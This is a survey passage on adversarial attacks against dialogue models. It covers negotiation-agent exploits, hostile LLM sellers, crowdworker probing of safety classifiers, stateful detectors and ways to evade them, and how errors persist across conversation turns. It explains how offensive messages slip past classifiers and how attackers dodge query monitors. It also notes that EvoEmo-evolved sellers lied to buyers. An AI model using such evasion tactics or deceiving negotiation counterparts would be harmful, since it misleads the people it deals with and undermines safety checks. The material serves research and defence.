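In one negotiation, the target wanted the book, which was worth 8 of its 10 points, and a hat. The combined attack sent "i want reasonable balls and book". The target immediately ended the conversation and claimed only the two hats, which were worth nothing to it. The message is slightly odd but clearly demands the balls and the book, so the target had good reason to refuse.

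The reactive attack is close to a static one because the conversation up to that point is fixed and the attacker can test thousands of versions on a private copy of the target. The conversation then ends immediately, so no later reply can disrupt the attack. In the combined attack, the attacker also chooses when to act, but only the learned opponent has a policy shaped by whole conversations.

The two-word limit applies to each message, and there is no limit for the whole conversation. It is fairly loose, since the human messages that Lewis and colleagues collected average only 7.6 words. Cheng and colleagues intended the limit to keep the messages fluent, and they did not require an altered message to keep its original meaning.

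### How much the attacks gained

The table gives the results against the reinforcement-learning agent in 2,000 random scenarios. The last column shows the share of negotiations in which the attacker outscored the target.

| Attack | Attacker's score | Target's score | Advantage | Attacker ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.05 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 44.70% |
| Reused sentences | 5.65 | 6.84 | −1.19 | 36.10% |
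| Preemptive | 6.78 | 6.01 | 0.77 | 69.23% |
| Learned opponent | 7.11 | 4.79 | 2.32 | 69.35% |
| Reactive | 8.72 | 3.77 | 4.95 | 90.23% |
| Combined | 8.73 | 2.95 | 5.78 | 86.93% |

In the first row, only 76% of negotiations ended in a deal, because the original rules did not guarantee one. In those deals, the two sides scored about 6.6 and 6.5, so they were still almost even. Guaranteeing a deal would therefore probably not have produced the large leads by itself, although it did protect the attacker whenever the target was confused about the terms as a result of the attack.

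The attack reduced the agent's advantage by about 5.7 points, not the 8.4 implied by the abstract. The abstract describes a fall from 2.68 to −5.76, but the 2.68 comes from games in which the reinforcement-learning agent played the weaker supervised agent. Against an ordinary opponent of its own strength, it was 0.05 points behind before the attack and 5.78 behind after it.

Choosing when to attack helped less than it appears to from the table. When Cheng and colleagues started the reactive attack after one, two, three or four turns, its advantage was 5.52, 4.95, 5.19 and 4.84 points, respectively. The combined attack beat the best of these by only 0.26 points. The attacker's score was almost the same under the combined attack as under the reactive attack in the table, and the extra advantage came from lowering the target's score.

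Reinforcement learning made the agent more resistant to the learned opponent, whose advantage against the supervised agent was 4.25. But it gave almost no protection against the combined attack, which had an advantage of 5.83 against the supervised agent and 5.78 against the agent trained with reinforcement learning.

### Why reused sentences failed

Cheng and colleagues also collected the last messages from negotiations that the attacker had won by a wide margin. The attacker sent one of these messages after three ordinary turns in a new negotiation, and did worse than without an attack.

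They attribute the failure to differences in item values and history. "Take book you get rest" was useful when the book was worth 1 to the attacker and the ball 5. In another game, the book might be worth 8 to the attacker, who would lose by giving it up. The target might also have claimed different items or already rejected the same division. A misspelled word can fool a second classifier because the correct label stays the same, but in this game a sentence's usefulness depends on the items and on what both sides have said.

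### Training against the opponent

To make the agent more robust, Cheng and colleagues alternated between training it and training the black-box opponent. The agent learned to reduce the opponent's advantage and the opponent learned to restore it, so neither could settle on a reply to one fixed strategy.

| Attack | Advantage before training | Advantage after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | −0.13 |
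| Reused sentences | −1.19 | −2.66 |
| Learned opponent | 2.32 | −1.80 |
| Preemptive | 0.77 | −1.77 |
| Reactive | 4.95 | 4.52 |
| Combined | 5.78 | 3.98 |
| Combined, with reused sentences instead of waiting | 5.70 | 3.93 |

The training worked best against the kind of opponent the agent had practised with. It hardly affected the reactive attack, which now had a larger advantage than the combined attack. An attacker with the target's weights would switch to the reactive attack, so the worst result in the tests improved only from 5.78 to 4.52.

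Cheng and colleagues found that it had become much harder to find a sentence that quickly ended the conversation. They suggest that the agent may have learned to notice slightly unnatural sentences. But the reactive attack, which depends on such sentences, still won by 4.52 points on average.

Unlike many defences for classifiers, this training did not harm ordinary performance. Against the original reinforcement-learning agent, the target's score rose from 5.00 to 6.64, and it reached a deal in 92% of negotiations, up from 76%.

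The result for the learned opponent is harder to interpret. It lost by 1.80 points on average, yet reportedly finished ahead in 63% of negotiations. Even if it won those by only one point each, it must have lost the others by about 6.5 points on average.

Cheng and colleagues also do not say whether they trained a fresh opponent against the finished agent. In the robot experiment, Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the blocker that lay on the ground, and the blocker's win rate fell from almost nine in ten to about one in ten. But a new blocker trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the old one had. It still lay on the ground, but now tripped the runner instead of confusing it. If the negotiation agent was tested only on the opponent from its own training, the result of −1.80 may be a poor guide to how it would do against a new one.

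Later work has extended this kind of training to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes using games where the players' interests partly conflict to train a model to cooperate but resist exploitation.

### Language models against hostile sellers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested language models as buyers of products from Amazon. The buyer has a secret budget, the seller has a secret cost, and they have six rounds to agree on a price. The buyer's reward for a deal is

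reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

For a cologne with a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24, a price of $30 gives a reward of (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24) ≈ 0.79. No deal gives 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

The seller was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers made it hostile by adding a short paragraph to its instructions. One version told it to beg desperately for a better price, another to insult and threaten the buyer, and a third to refuse almost every offer. They tested each buyer on 128 products, usually four times per product. One buyer was another copy of the Qwen3 model, which they had trained by reinforcement learning against the default seller.

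| Buyer | Default seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The detailed results list 0.23 for GPT-5.4 against the insulting seller and 0.03 against the unyielding one, so the trained buyer may lead it under insults by a factor of about two instead of four.

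Liu and colleagues attribute the general-purpose models' low rewards with the begging seller to "artificial empathy". A better test of this compares each model's rewards with the begging and default sellers, rather than comparing the model with the trained buyer. GPT-5.4's reward fell by only 0.02 when the seller begged, while the trained buyer's fell by 0.07. GPT-5.4 bargained poorly with both sellers, so begging explains little of its low reward.

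GPT-5.4 reached a deal in only about 7% of negotiations with the unyielding seller, compared with 92% with the default seller. The unyielding seller therefore earned nothing in most cases, so the buyer's low reward does not necessarily mean that the seller exploited it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) found a similar effect of pressure in its own negotiation tests, where failed deals largely cancelled out the gains from persuasion and coercion. Deception, however, raised the negotiator's average score by about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

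The untrained Qwen3 buyer made a more serious mistake. It offered more than its budget in 10% of negotiations with the default seller and in 37% with the unyielding one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure rose from 16% to 52%. The unyielding seller led both buyers to break an explicit instruction more often, and a real seller could profit from this.

The hostile sellers write new messages instead of altering existing ones, so they are not perturbation attacks. The researchers wrote each personality in advance and used it against every buyer, without searching for words that would mislead a particular model. The seller responds to the buyer's messages, but its personality stays the same even if it isn't working. An opponent trained against GPT-5.4 could probably do more damage.

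*EvoEmo* (2025) comes closer to such an opponent. It uses evolutionary search to find emotional strategies that maximise a negotiator's final payoff. The payoff did not penalise dishonesty, and some of the resulting sellers manipulated or deceived the buyer, for example by lying about "another interested buyer".

The trained buyer in the study by Liu and colleagues is itself a learned opponent that targets the seller. Early in training, it made such low opening offers that many negotiations failed, but it later learned to open low and still reach a deal. For the cologne, it opened at $10 and paid $30, while the untrained model opened at $50 and paid its full budget of $56. The test limited the buyer's gains by blocking any sale below the seller's cost.

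The buyer's strategy also worked against a seller it had not faced before. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41, still more than twice the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 achieved as the buyer. In the item-division game, by contrast, reused sentences had failed even against the same target. A policy is easier to transfer than reused sentences because it can adjust each offer to the new seller's replies.

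## People probing a dialogue safety classifier in rounds

The opponent in the item-division game learned the agent's weaknesses by reinforcement learning over many negotiations, but people can find a model's weaknesses in far fewer attempts. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe, then used those messages to improve the classifier.

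### The loop

The method has four steps:

1. Build a classifier. The first version was a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of them offensive.
2. Let crowdworkers try to break it. They write messages they consider offensive and immediately see the classifier's verdict.
3. Fix it by retraining on the messages it missed, together with those from earlier rounds and the Wikipedia comments.
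4. Repeat with the new classifier.

A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with someone the writer had just met online. Workers could earn five points per session and had two tries at each point, so they could learn from a failed message. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the newest classifier and the original one.

Each of three rounds produced 1,000 messages. For comparison, the researchers collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. They added nine safe messages for every offensive one, taken from conversations between people getting to know each other. Two other workers checked each safe message. Dinan and colleagues describe the offensive messages as clearly offensive, but give no figures for how often people agreed.

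| Round | Share of messages that got through | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 4.56 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 2.56 |
| 3 | 18.3% | 1.60 |

The first figure overstates the workers' skill. The original classifier also missed 42% of the offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to beat it, probably because chat differs from Wikipedia comments.

The later drop seems to come from the retraining rather than from weaker attempts, because the original classifier would have let through 83% of the messages workers tried in round 3, a higher share than in round 1.

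### Comparison with ordinary data

The table compares classifiers trained on different amounts of standard data (written without trying to fool a classifier) and adversarial data. The figures are F1 scores for the offensive class.

| Test messages | Original | 1,000 standard | 3,000 standard | 1,000 adversarial | 3,000 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.0 |
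| Standard | 68.1 | 83.3 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 51.7 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 59.9 |

The zeros follow from the collection method, which kept only messages that those classifiers had missed.

On round 3, the classifier with 3,000 adversarial messages scored 59.9, compared with 13.7 for the one with 3,000 standard messages. But it had an advantage, because its training data included other messages from the same round. The classifier with 1,000 adversarial messages allows a fairer comparison, because it was not trained on any messages from round 3 and the workers in that round were not trying to beat it. It still scored 32.1, more than twice the score of the classifier with 3,000 standard messages. The difference is based on few cases, however, since each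 round's test has only 100 offensive messages, of which these two classifiers caught 22 and 8 respectively.

No workers attacked the classifiers trained on standard data, so the experiment doesn't show how well those classifiers would have resisted such attacks.

Adversarial training also produced more false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, three rounds raised the share of offensive comments caught from 82% to 86%, but the share of flagged comments that were actually safe rose from 15% to 29%.

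### What people do that word substitution does not

A worker probing the classifier can write anything offensive, whereas a synonym attack has to preserve the meaning of a given text. Dinan and colleagues had annotators examine 100 standard messages and 100 from the first adversarial round, without telling them which were which.

| Feature | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
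| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Requires knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

One worker wrote about "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive. Other messages relied on the reader knowing, for example, that many cultures find eating cats offensive. Replacing "idiot" with synonyms would not produce either kind of message. The targets also changed, with bullying falling from 60% of messages to 28% and attacks on protected groups rising from 16% to 25%.

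The adversarial percentages add up to 67, so in at least 33 of the 100 messages, the workers fooled the classifier without using any of the listed features.

The workers also needed very few queries, since they had only two tries per point. *TextHacker* (2022) describes an automatic word-substitution attack on Amazon's text classification service that was allowed 2,000 queries. But that attack had to alter a given film review without changing its meaning much, while a worker whose message failed could write a completely different insult.

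### Replies that are offensive only in context

In the next stage, workers saw part of a recorded conversation and wrote an offensive reply that had to get past both the original classifier and the one from round 3. Both classifiers took only the reply as input.

In one conversation, a speaker mentioned working at a gas station. The crowdworker replied, "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station". The reply is harmless by itself but in context belittles the first speaker's job. Similarly, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is encouraging after most questions but cruel after "Should I hurt myself?"

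The average score rose from 1.60 to 2.89, although the workers faced the strongest classifier so far. They could imply something offensive, and their replies were shorter than messages in the earlier rounds.

The size of this effect is uncertain because two reported figures conflict. Dinan and colleagues also report that 76.8% of the replies got through. With two tries per point, that should give a score of about

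5 × (1 − 0.232²) ≈ 4.7

The same calculation comes within about 0.1 of the scores in the first three rounds. Both figures for this stage do show that context made the task easier than in round 3.

The researchers collected 3,000 of these replies, again added nine safe replies for each, and trained classifiers with and without the preceding dialogue. One version of BERT received an extra signal marking which words belonged to the reply and which to the preceding dialogue.

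| Classifier | F1, reply only | F1, with dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, which averages word embeddings | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT, with reply and history marked | 59.0 | 66.4 |

Given the dialogue history, fastText scored only slightly higher than the 18 or so that a classifier would get by flagging every reply. fastText averages over all the words, so with a 50-word history and an 8-word reply, the reply contributes only 14% of the average. BERT can relate particular words in the reply to earlier ones, and it improved most when it could tell the reply from the history.

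Even without the dialogue, BERT scored 59.0. Some replies were probably offensive by themselves. The classifier may also have recognised differences in style, since the safe replies came from ordinary conversations and the offensive ones from people trying to beat a classifier. A stricter test would pair the same reply with two histories, only one of which makes it offensive. A classifier that ignored the history would get at most one of each pair right.

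The same dependence on context affects perturbation tests. It isn't enough for an altered reply to resemble the original. People who read the complete exchange have to agree that

label(history, reply) = label(altered history, altered reply)

Replacing "gas station" with "bank" in the worker's reply would remove most of the insult, so a classifier would be right to mark the new reply safe. Changing the conversation history can have the same effect. The original reply would be harmless if the other speaker had said they worked at a bakery. A test that made this change but kept the old label would count a correct verdict as a mistake.

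Detectors often still ignore context. According to *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), most earlier methods for finding malicious sentences judge each sentence in isolation. The method it proposes measures how much a sentence changes the embedding of the user's request and the surrounding text:

effect of a sentence = embedding of the whole − embedding without the sentence

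The multi-turn stage was still a static attack because workers replied to a recorded conversation. They could adapt to the classifier's verdicts, but no other speaker answered them.

### Whether the data helps the next model

Messages that fool one model may exploit faults its successor doesn't have. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) examined this in a randomised experiment. Crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, either to fool a particular model or with no model involved. The table shows how often RoBERTa's answers exactly matched the correct ones after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind.

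| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on standard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 12.8% |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers) | 34.1% | 24.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 37.0% | 47.0% |

Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT also helped the model answer questions people wrote to fool it, so RoBERTa and BERT shared some weaknesses. But after this training, RoBERTa did worse on most ordinary questions from other sources. DROP was an exception, which fits the pattern because its creators also collected its questions adversarially.

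One likely reason is that workers avoid whatever the model does well. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of those that fooled BERT. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT is therefore trained on fewer questions about dates.

More rounds may reduce this problem. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds in which workers wrote statements that did or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs. Other workers checked the labels. Standard data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but adversarial data did better in the end, especially when the researchers updated the target model after every round.

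They then trained ALBERT, a newer model that the workers had never faced, on the data. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with standard data and to 85.8% with data collected against the updated model. This advantage was small, and each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one. The advantage also appeared only on new statements about the same ten paragraphs. On two other datasets, all the methods gave similar results.

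### Recognising an attacker from a series of queries

A service could also look for signs that a user is searching for an adversarial input. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed this for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector stores each user's recent queries and calculates the average distance from a new image to the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the distance is too small, the service closes the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would raise an alarm.

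Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections in 14,720 queries and the other 6,377 in 325,200. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is as early as the detector can respond, because it needs 50 earlier images and starts again after each alarm. An attacker using the first method would need nearly 300 accounts to produce one adversarial example.

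Some text attacks would finish before such a detector could respond. BERT-Attack needed an average of 16 queries per text on SNLI, and Dinan's workers could send at most ten messages in a session. Charmer, which uses about 1,330 queries for a single edit, could trigger roughly 26 alarms.

An attacker can also disguise the queries, for example by randomly changing the brightness of each image. In tests by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, the detector still flagged each such attack at least 100 times. But it cannot detect a search run on a private copy of the model.

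Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) report in *Blacklight* that their similarity detector for images also works for text classification. It compares queries from all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. However, harmless queries can also resemble each other, such as successive frames from a security camera. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) therefore add a second check for images. It looks for the pattern that attackers leave in the scores over time by choosing each query in response to the last result. Their method wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless sequences, compared with 42% for an existing detector.

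In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) consider stateful defences for language models promising against users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) present a more specific version, AdvGuard, designed to protect a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. AdvGuard first checks each message by itself. It then links the message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, and a neural network classifies the resulting pattern of links.

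In tests that mixed attacks with harmless queries, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless queries. It also worked against attackers that adapted to its refusals. However, these attackers were trying to extract hidden text, not find a harmful synonym or typo. AdvGuard is also designed for attackers who don't spread their queries over several accounts.

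*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines attackers who use many accounts to copy a model by collecting its answers. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns. A monitor that checked for accounts changing topic together caught them in 86% to 100% of the weeks tested, with about 2% false alarms. But it cannot distinguish them from a customer testing a model from ten accounts, and no monitor that uses only queries can detect a campaign that exactly imitates ordinary traffic.

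People who write each attempt from scratch are also hard to detect by looking for similar queries. A synonym search sends many sentences that differ by a word or two, but a worker's second insult may have nothing in common with the first. An honest user who rephrases a misunderstood question could look more like an attacker than the worker does.

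## How earlier turns affect later answers in large language models

If a model misinterprets a question, its mistaken reply stays in the conversation history even after the user rewords the question. In tests on recorded dialogues, the surrounding turns often weakened the effect of editing a single message. But they can also preserve an error if the model treats its own wrong reply as correct.

### The same task whole and in pieces

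Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared how models handle a task when they receive it all at once and gradually. They split each instruction into pieces, and a second language model, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per turn. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will say three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

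Across six kinds of task, 15 models averaged about 90% accuracy when given the whole instruction at once and 65% when given it in pieces over multiple turns. Accuracy fell even in two-turn conversations. It fell even though the models had several chances to answer, and a conversation counted as a success as soon as one answer was correct.

Laban and Hayashi also found that the models' best results fell only slightly, but the gap between best and worst grew considerably, so the models had mostly become less reliable rather than less able. They tended to propose complete solutions too early, guess the missing details, and then rely on those guesses.

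Splitting a task also rewords it, which could make it harder. As a control, Laban and Hayashi gave the models all the pieces as a list in one message. If a model succeeds with the list but fails in the conversation, the failure comes from spreading the task over several turns rather than from the rewording.

### Replacing the model's own replies

A model might struggle to combine information that arrives in pieces even if it has said nothing wrong in between. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, therefore tried to isolate the effect of the model's own replies. They gave five models 627 tasks, both whole and in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the tasks lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest on whole tasks but did not have the smallest drop.

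They then replaced every model reply except the last in the finished conversations with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Splitting the tasks had lowered scores by 0.186 on average, so removing the models' own replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that require calling software tools but fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because the models lost drafts they could have improved. DeepSeek's average fell by 0.149, while the other four models' averages rose. On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, the replacement fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

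In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues replaced replies with "Acknowledged", repeated until each replacement had as many words as the original. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the word appeared only once, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversations.

### Changing one reply at a time

To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues developed a method they call Turn Surgery:

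1. Take a conversation in which the model did clearly worse than it had with the whole task.
2. Replace one of its earlier replies with "Acknowledged".
3. Replay the recorded user messages that followed, and let the model write new replies to them.
4. Compare the score of the new final answer with the original score.
5. Start again from the original conversation and replace a different reply.

They did this with 237 conversations, which gave 1,440 edited versions. Replacing a reply improved the final answer 31.5% of the time, made no difference 57.6% and made it worse 10.8%. At least one replacement helped in 151 of the conversations (63.7%). In 100 of those, several different replacements each helped, so there was often no single turn at which the conversation went wrong.

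Replacing an early reply helped slightly more than replacing a late one, but the correlation with position was only −0.139. The number of turns left before the end had almost no relation to the effect (−0.005). Position should matter more if errors always grew (favoring early replies) or simply faded (favoring late ones).

Some of the improvement may be due to chance. Li and colleagues compared each edited version with the original conversation instead of an unedited replay, and a model can answer the same input differently on another run. They had also selected conversations that went badly, so when an answer can only be right or wrong, a new run could only match or improve on the original result.

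Each conversation had about six replies to replace. If each replay had, for example, an independent 10% chance of succeeding by luck, about 47% of the failed conversations (1 − 0.9⁶) would have at least one success. Li and colleagues report 48.4% for tasks with right or wrong answers. Luck probably explains much less of their result than this example suggests, because they used a setting that minimises randomness. When they repeated the tests for 60 of the largest effects, 43 had the same outcome (better, unchanged or worse) in all three runs.

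They also compared Qwen3-14B's internal representations of the later user messages with and without each replacement. Within the same conversation, replacements that improved the answer changed these representations slightly more than replacements that had no effect. Important replies therefore still had a measurable influence in later turns, but no single internal sign identified them on every kind of task.

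Turn Surgery keeps the user's later messages fixed, as any replay does. It also removes a whole model reply, a much larger change than a typo in a user's message.

### Changes that the user has withdrawn

A user can also introduce a misleading detail and then take it back. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this with eight models on 414 tasks adapted from Laban and Hayashi. Even without a withdrawn detail, spreading a task over several turns lowered mean accuracy from 91.73% to 55.43%. Averaged across models, this loss was uneven between kinds of task.

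| Kind of task | Whole task | In pieces | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 86.9% | 74.8% | 12.1 |
| Maths | 93.6% | 64.1% | 29.5 |
| Tool calls | 94.8% | 45.6% | 49.3 |
| Database queries | 91.5% | 38.7% | 52.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were at least 85% accurate on programming in every version of the conversation, but only 43% and 36% accurate, respectively, on database queries given in pieces.

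Part of the drop in database scores may come from the test itself. Five of the eight models, from several developers, each solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks when the tasks were given in pieces, which would be an odd coincidence if the scores depended only on the models' abilities. Chen, Chen and colleagues also scored only the last reply, so a model that gave the right query earlier got no credit if it ended with something else.

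In the other versions, they inserted two extra user messages partway through the conversation.

| Inserted messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| Two questions about an existing requirement | 51.0% |
| A proposed change, then acceptance | 49.9% |
| A proposed change, then rejection | 47.4% |

In one task, Jairus earns $0.80 per job and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 jobs, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user suggested changing Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then rejected the change. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8.

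Across ten models, 59.63% of the answers that became wrong after a rejection contained the rejected detail. The check included explanations, so some of these answers may have mentioned the detail without using it. The confusion also occurs within a single message, where accuracy fell from 91.7% for the task alone to 84.2% when the proposal and its rejection were included.

Repetition made the losses larger. In a test of four models, four rounds of proposal and rejection lowered accuracy by 20.77 points, while four rounds of neutral questions lowered it by 8.13. Accuracy did not recover when the conversation moved on. Four rounds of neutral questions after a rejected proposal lowered it by another 2.72 points. The same questions lowered accuracy more when nobody had proposed a change, so the proposal's own effect may have been fading even as accuracy fell.

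### Errors planted in the previous turn

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, put errors into the history themselves. Their benchmark has 801 questions on medicine, finance and law, each of which comes at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. They selected 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well on their own, then rewrote the previous turn in three ways:

- correct information unrelated to the question
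- false information unrelated to the question
- false information related to the question

GPT-4o's answers became less factual with each step down this list, and related errors caused by far the largest drop. Some decline was likely under any new history, because the researchers had picked questions that GPT-4o had already answered well. The differences between the three kinds of history are therefore more informative than the overall drop.

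The danger of a planted error depends on whether it is relevant to the next question. If a user asks for the maximum dose of a drug, a false dose in the previous turn could end up in the answer, while a false approval date may have little effect. Like the flawed arguments that misled the decision model Jev, a planted error adds a new claim instead of rewording an old one.

Good earlier replies can also improve a later answer. For 100 finance questions, Chen, Huang and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B's earlier replies with answers they had written from reliable sources. The model then did better on the final question than it did with its own replies or with the question alone. In ordinary conversations, the quality of the earlier replies correlated moderately (0.36) with the factual quality of the last one.

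The length of the history affected accuracy less. As the history grew, Qwen2.5-7B's factual score fell only slightly, though the model used more words for each correct fact.

### Repairing the history

If old replies can mislead a model, a chat system could shorten or clean the history before the model reads it. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) condenses the history in the background, normally four turns at a time. When the user writes the sixth message, the model receives a condensed version of the first four turns and the full text of the fifth. A language model condenses the turns, guided by worked examples that show when to keep the user's exact words. The system follows a simple rule to leave the history unchanged if the user has supplied a lot of text and the replies keep returning to the same terms.

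They tested this on ten datasets. The table covers the five that they scored by accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy, condensed | Tokens of history, full | Tokens of history, condensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 81.13% | 86.79% | 165 | 124 |
| Maths | 83.45% | 84.80% | 1,260 | 354 |
| Programming | 74.67% | 77.33% | 539 | 272 |
| Database queries | 76.95% | 79.44% | 105 | 104 |
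| Recalling earlier turns | 94.22% | 92.22% | 1,258 | 562 |

The method clearly saves tokens, by up to 72% in ten-turn conversations. The evidence that it improves answers is weaker, because the difference in performance across all ten datasets was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). On database queries, accuracy rose by 2.5 points even though condensing removed only one token on average. The method can hardly have caused that gain, and the similar gains on maths and programming may also be partly due to chance.

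With the full history, Llama 3.3 70B also scored much higher on database queries (77%) than the models in the study by Chen, Chen and colleagues (43% or less). Both studies adapted the tasks of Laban and Hayashi, and Llama 3.3 70B is older than most of the models Chen, Chen and colleagues tested. This strengthens the suspicion that their test held the scores down.

Singh and colleagues also added one or two unnecessary turns to the conversations. Repeated turns and fillers such as "Um" each lowered performance by 2.5% to 3%, and remarks on a related but irrelevant topic lowered it by almost 8%. A filler doesn't change the user's meaning, so it is closer to a perturbation than a planted error is. Condensing the conversation history improved performance by about 4% to 7% in these tests.

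If the model that condenses the conversation history misinterprets a misspelled word, its misinterpretation could replace the user's original text, and the main model could no longer detect the mistake.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to remove only the misreadings. Suppose a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." The right flight is now excluded, and no later question about price or airline can bring it back. When the user rejects a suggestion, their method, Loci, estimates which recorded requirement is wrong:

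chance that a requirement is wrong = total probability of the options it rules out

For example, suppose four equally likely flights remain after the rejection, and each breaks exactly one recorded requirement. If three break the time limit and one breaks the price limit, the time limit has a 75% chance of being wrong. Loci drops a requirement if this chance is high, asks the user about it if the chance is moderate, and otherwise keeps it. In conversations from four domains, it needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative. However, it needs a limited set of options to compare, which many conversations don't have.

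Other repairs give the model better information or better training. Looking up evidence at every turn raised Qwen2.5-7B's factual score on KnowMT-Bench from 17.7 to 41.0. Looking it up only for the final question raised the score to 40.2, so nearly all the gain came from the evidence for that question rather than from more accurate earlier answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained four models to respond to a task spread across a conversation as they would if it were given in one message, which raised mean accuracy from 40.3% to 51.1%.

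### Typos and paraphrases in agents' instructions

These experiments show how an error can persist, but not that a typo or synonym would start one. They split tasks, add claims or replace whole replies, and nobody searches for the most harmful change. Chen, Chen and colleagues let their simulated user make typos, but did not compare conversations with and without them. For a typo to cause a wrong final answer, two things have to happen:

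chance of failure = chance that the model misreads the typo × chance that the misreading survives

If a model misreads 2% of random typos and 30% of those misreadings carry over into later answers (both figures are hypothetical), only 0.6% of random typos cause a later failure. An attacker who finds a typo that the model always misreads would succeed 30% of the time.

A misreading can do damage in more ways when the model is an agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, because an agent acts on what it has understood. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, cite a reported software failure in which an agent copied a user's misspelling into the name of a tool that didn't exist, and the program crashed. They tested 21 models on 199 requests. Typos and paraphrases in the request or in the tools' descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 5%, compared with about 40%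 for misleading information about the tools and about 30% for temporary tool errors. However, each test was a single request, so there were no later turns for a misreading to affect.

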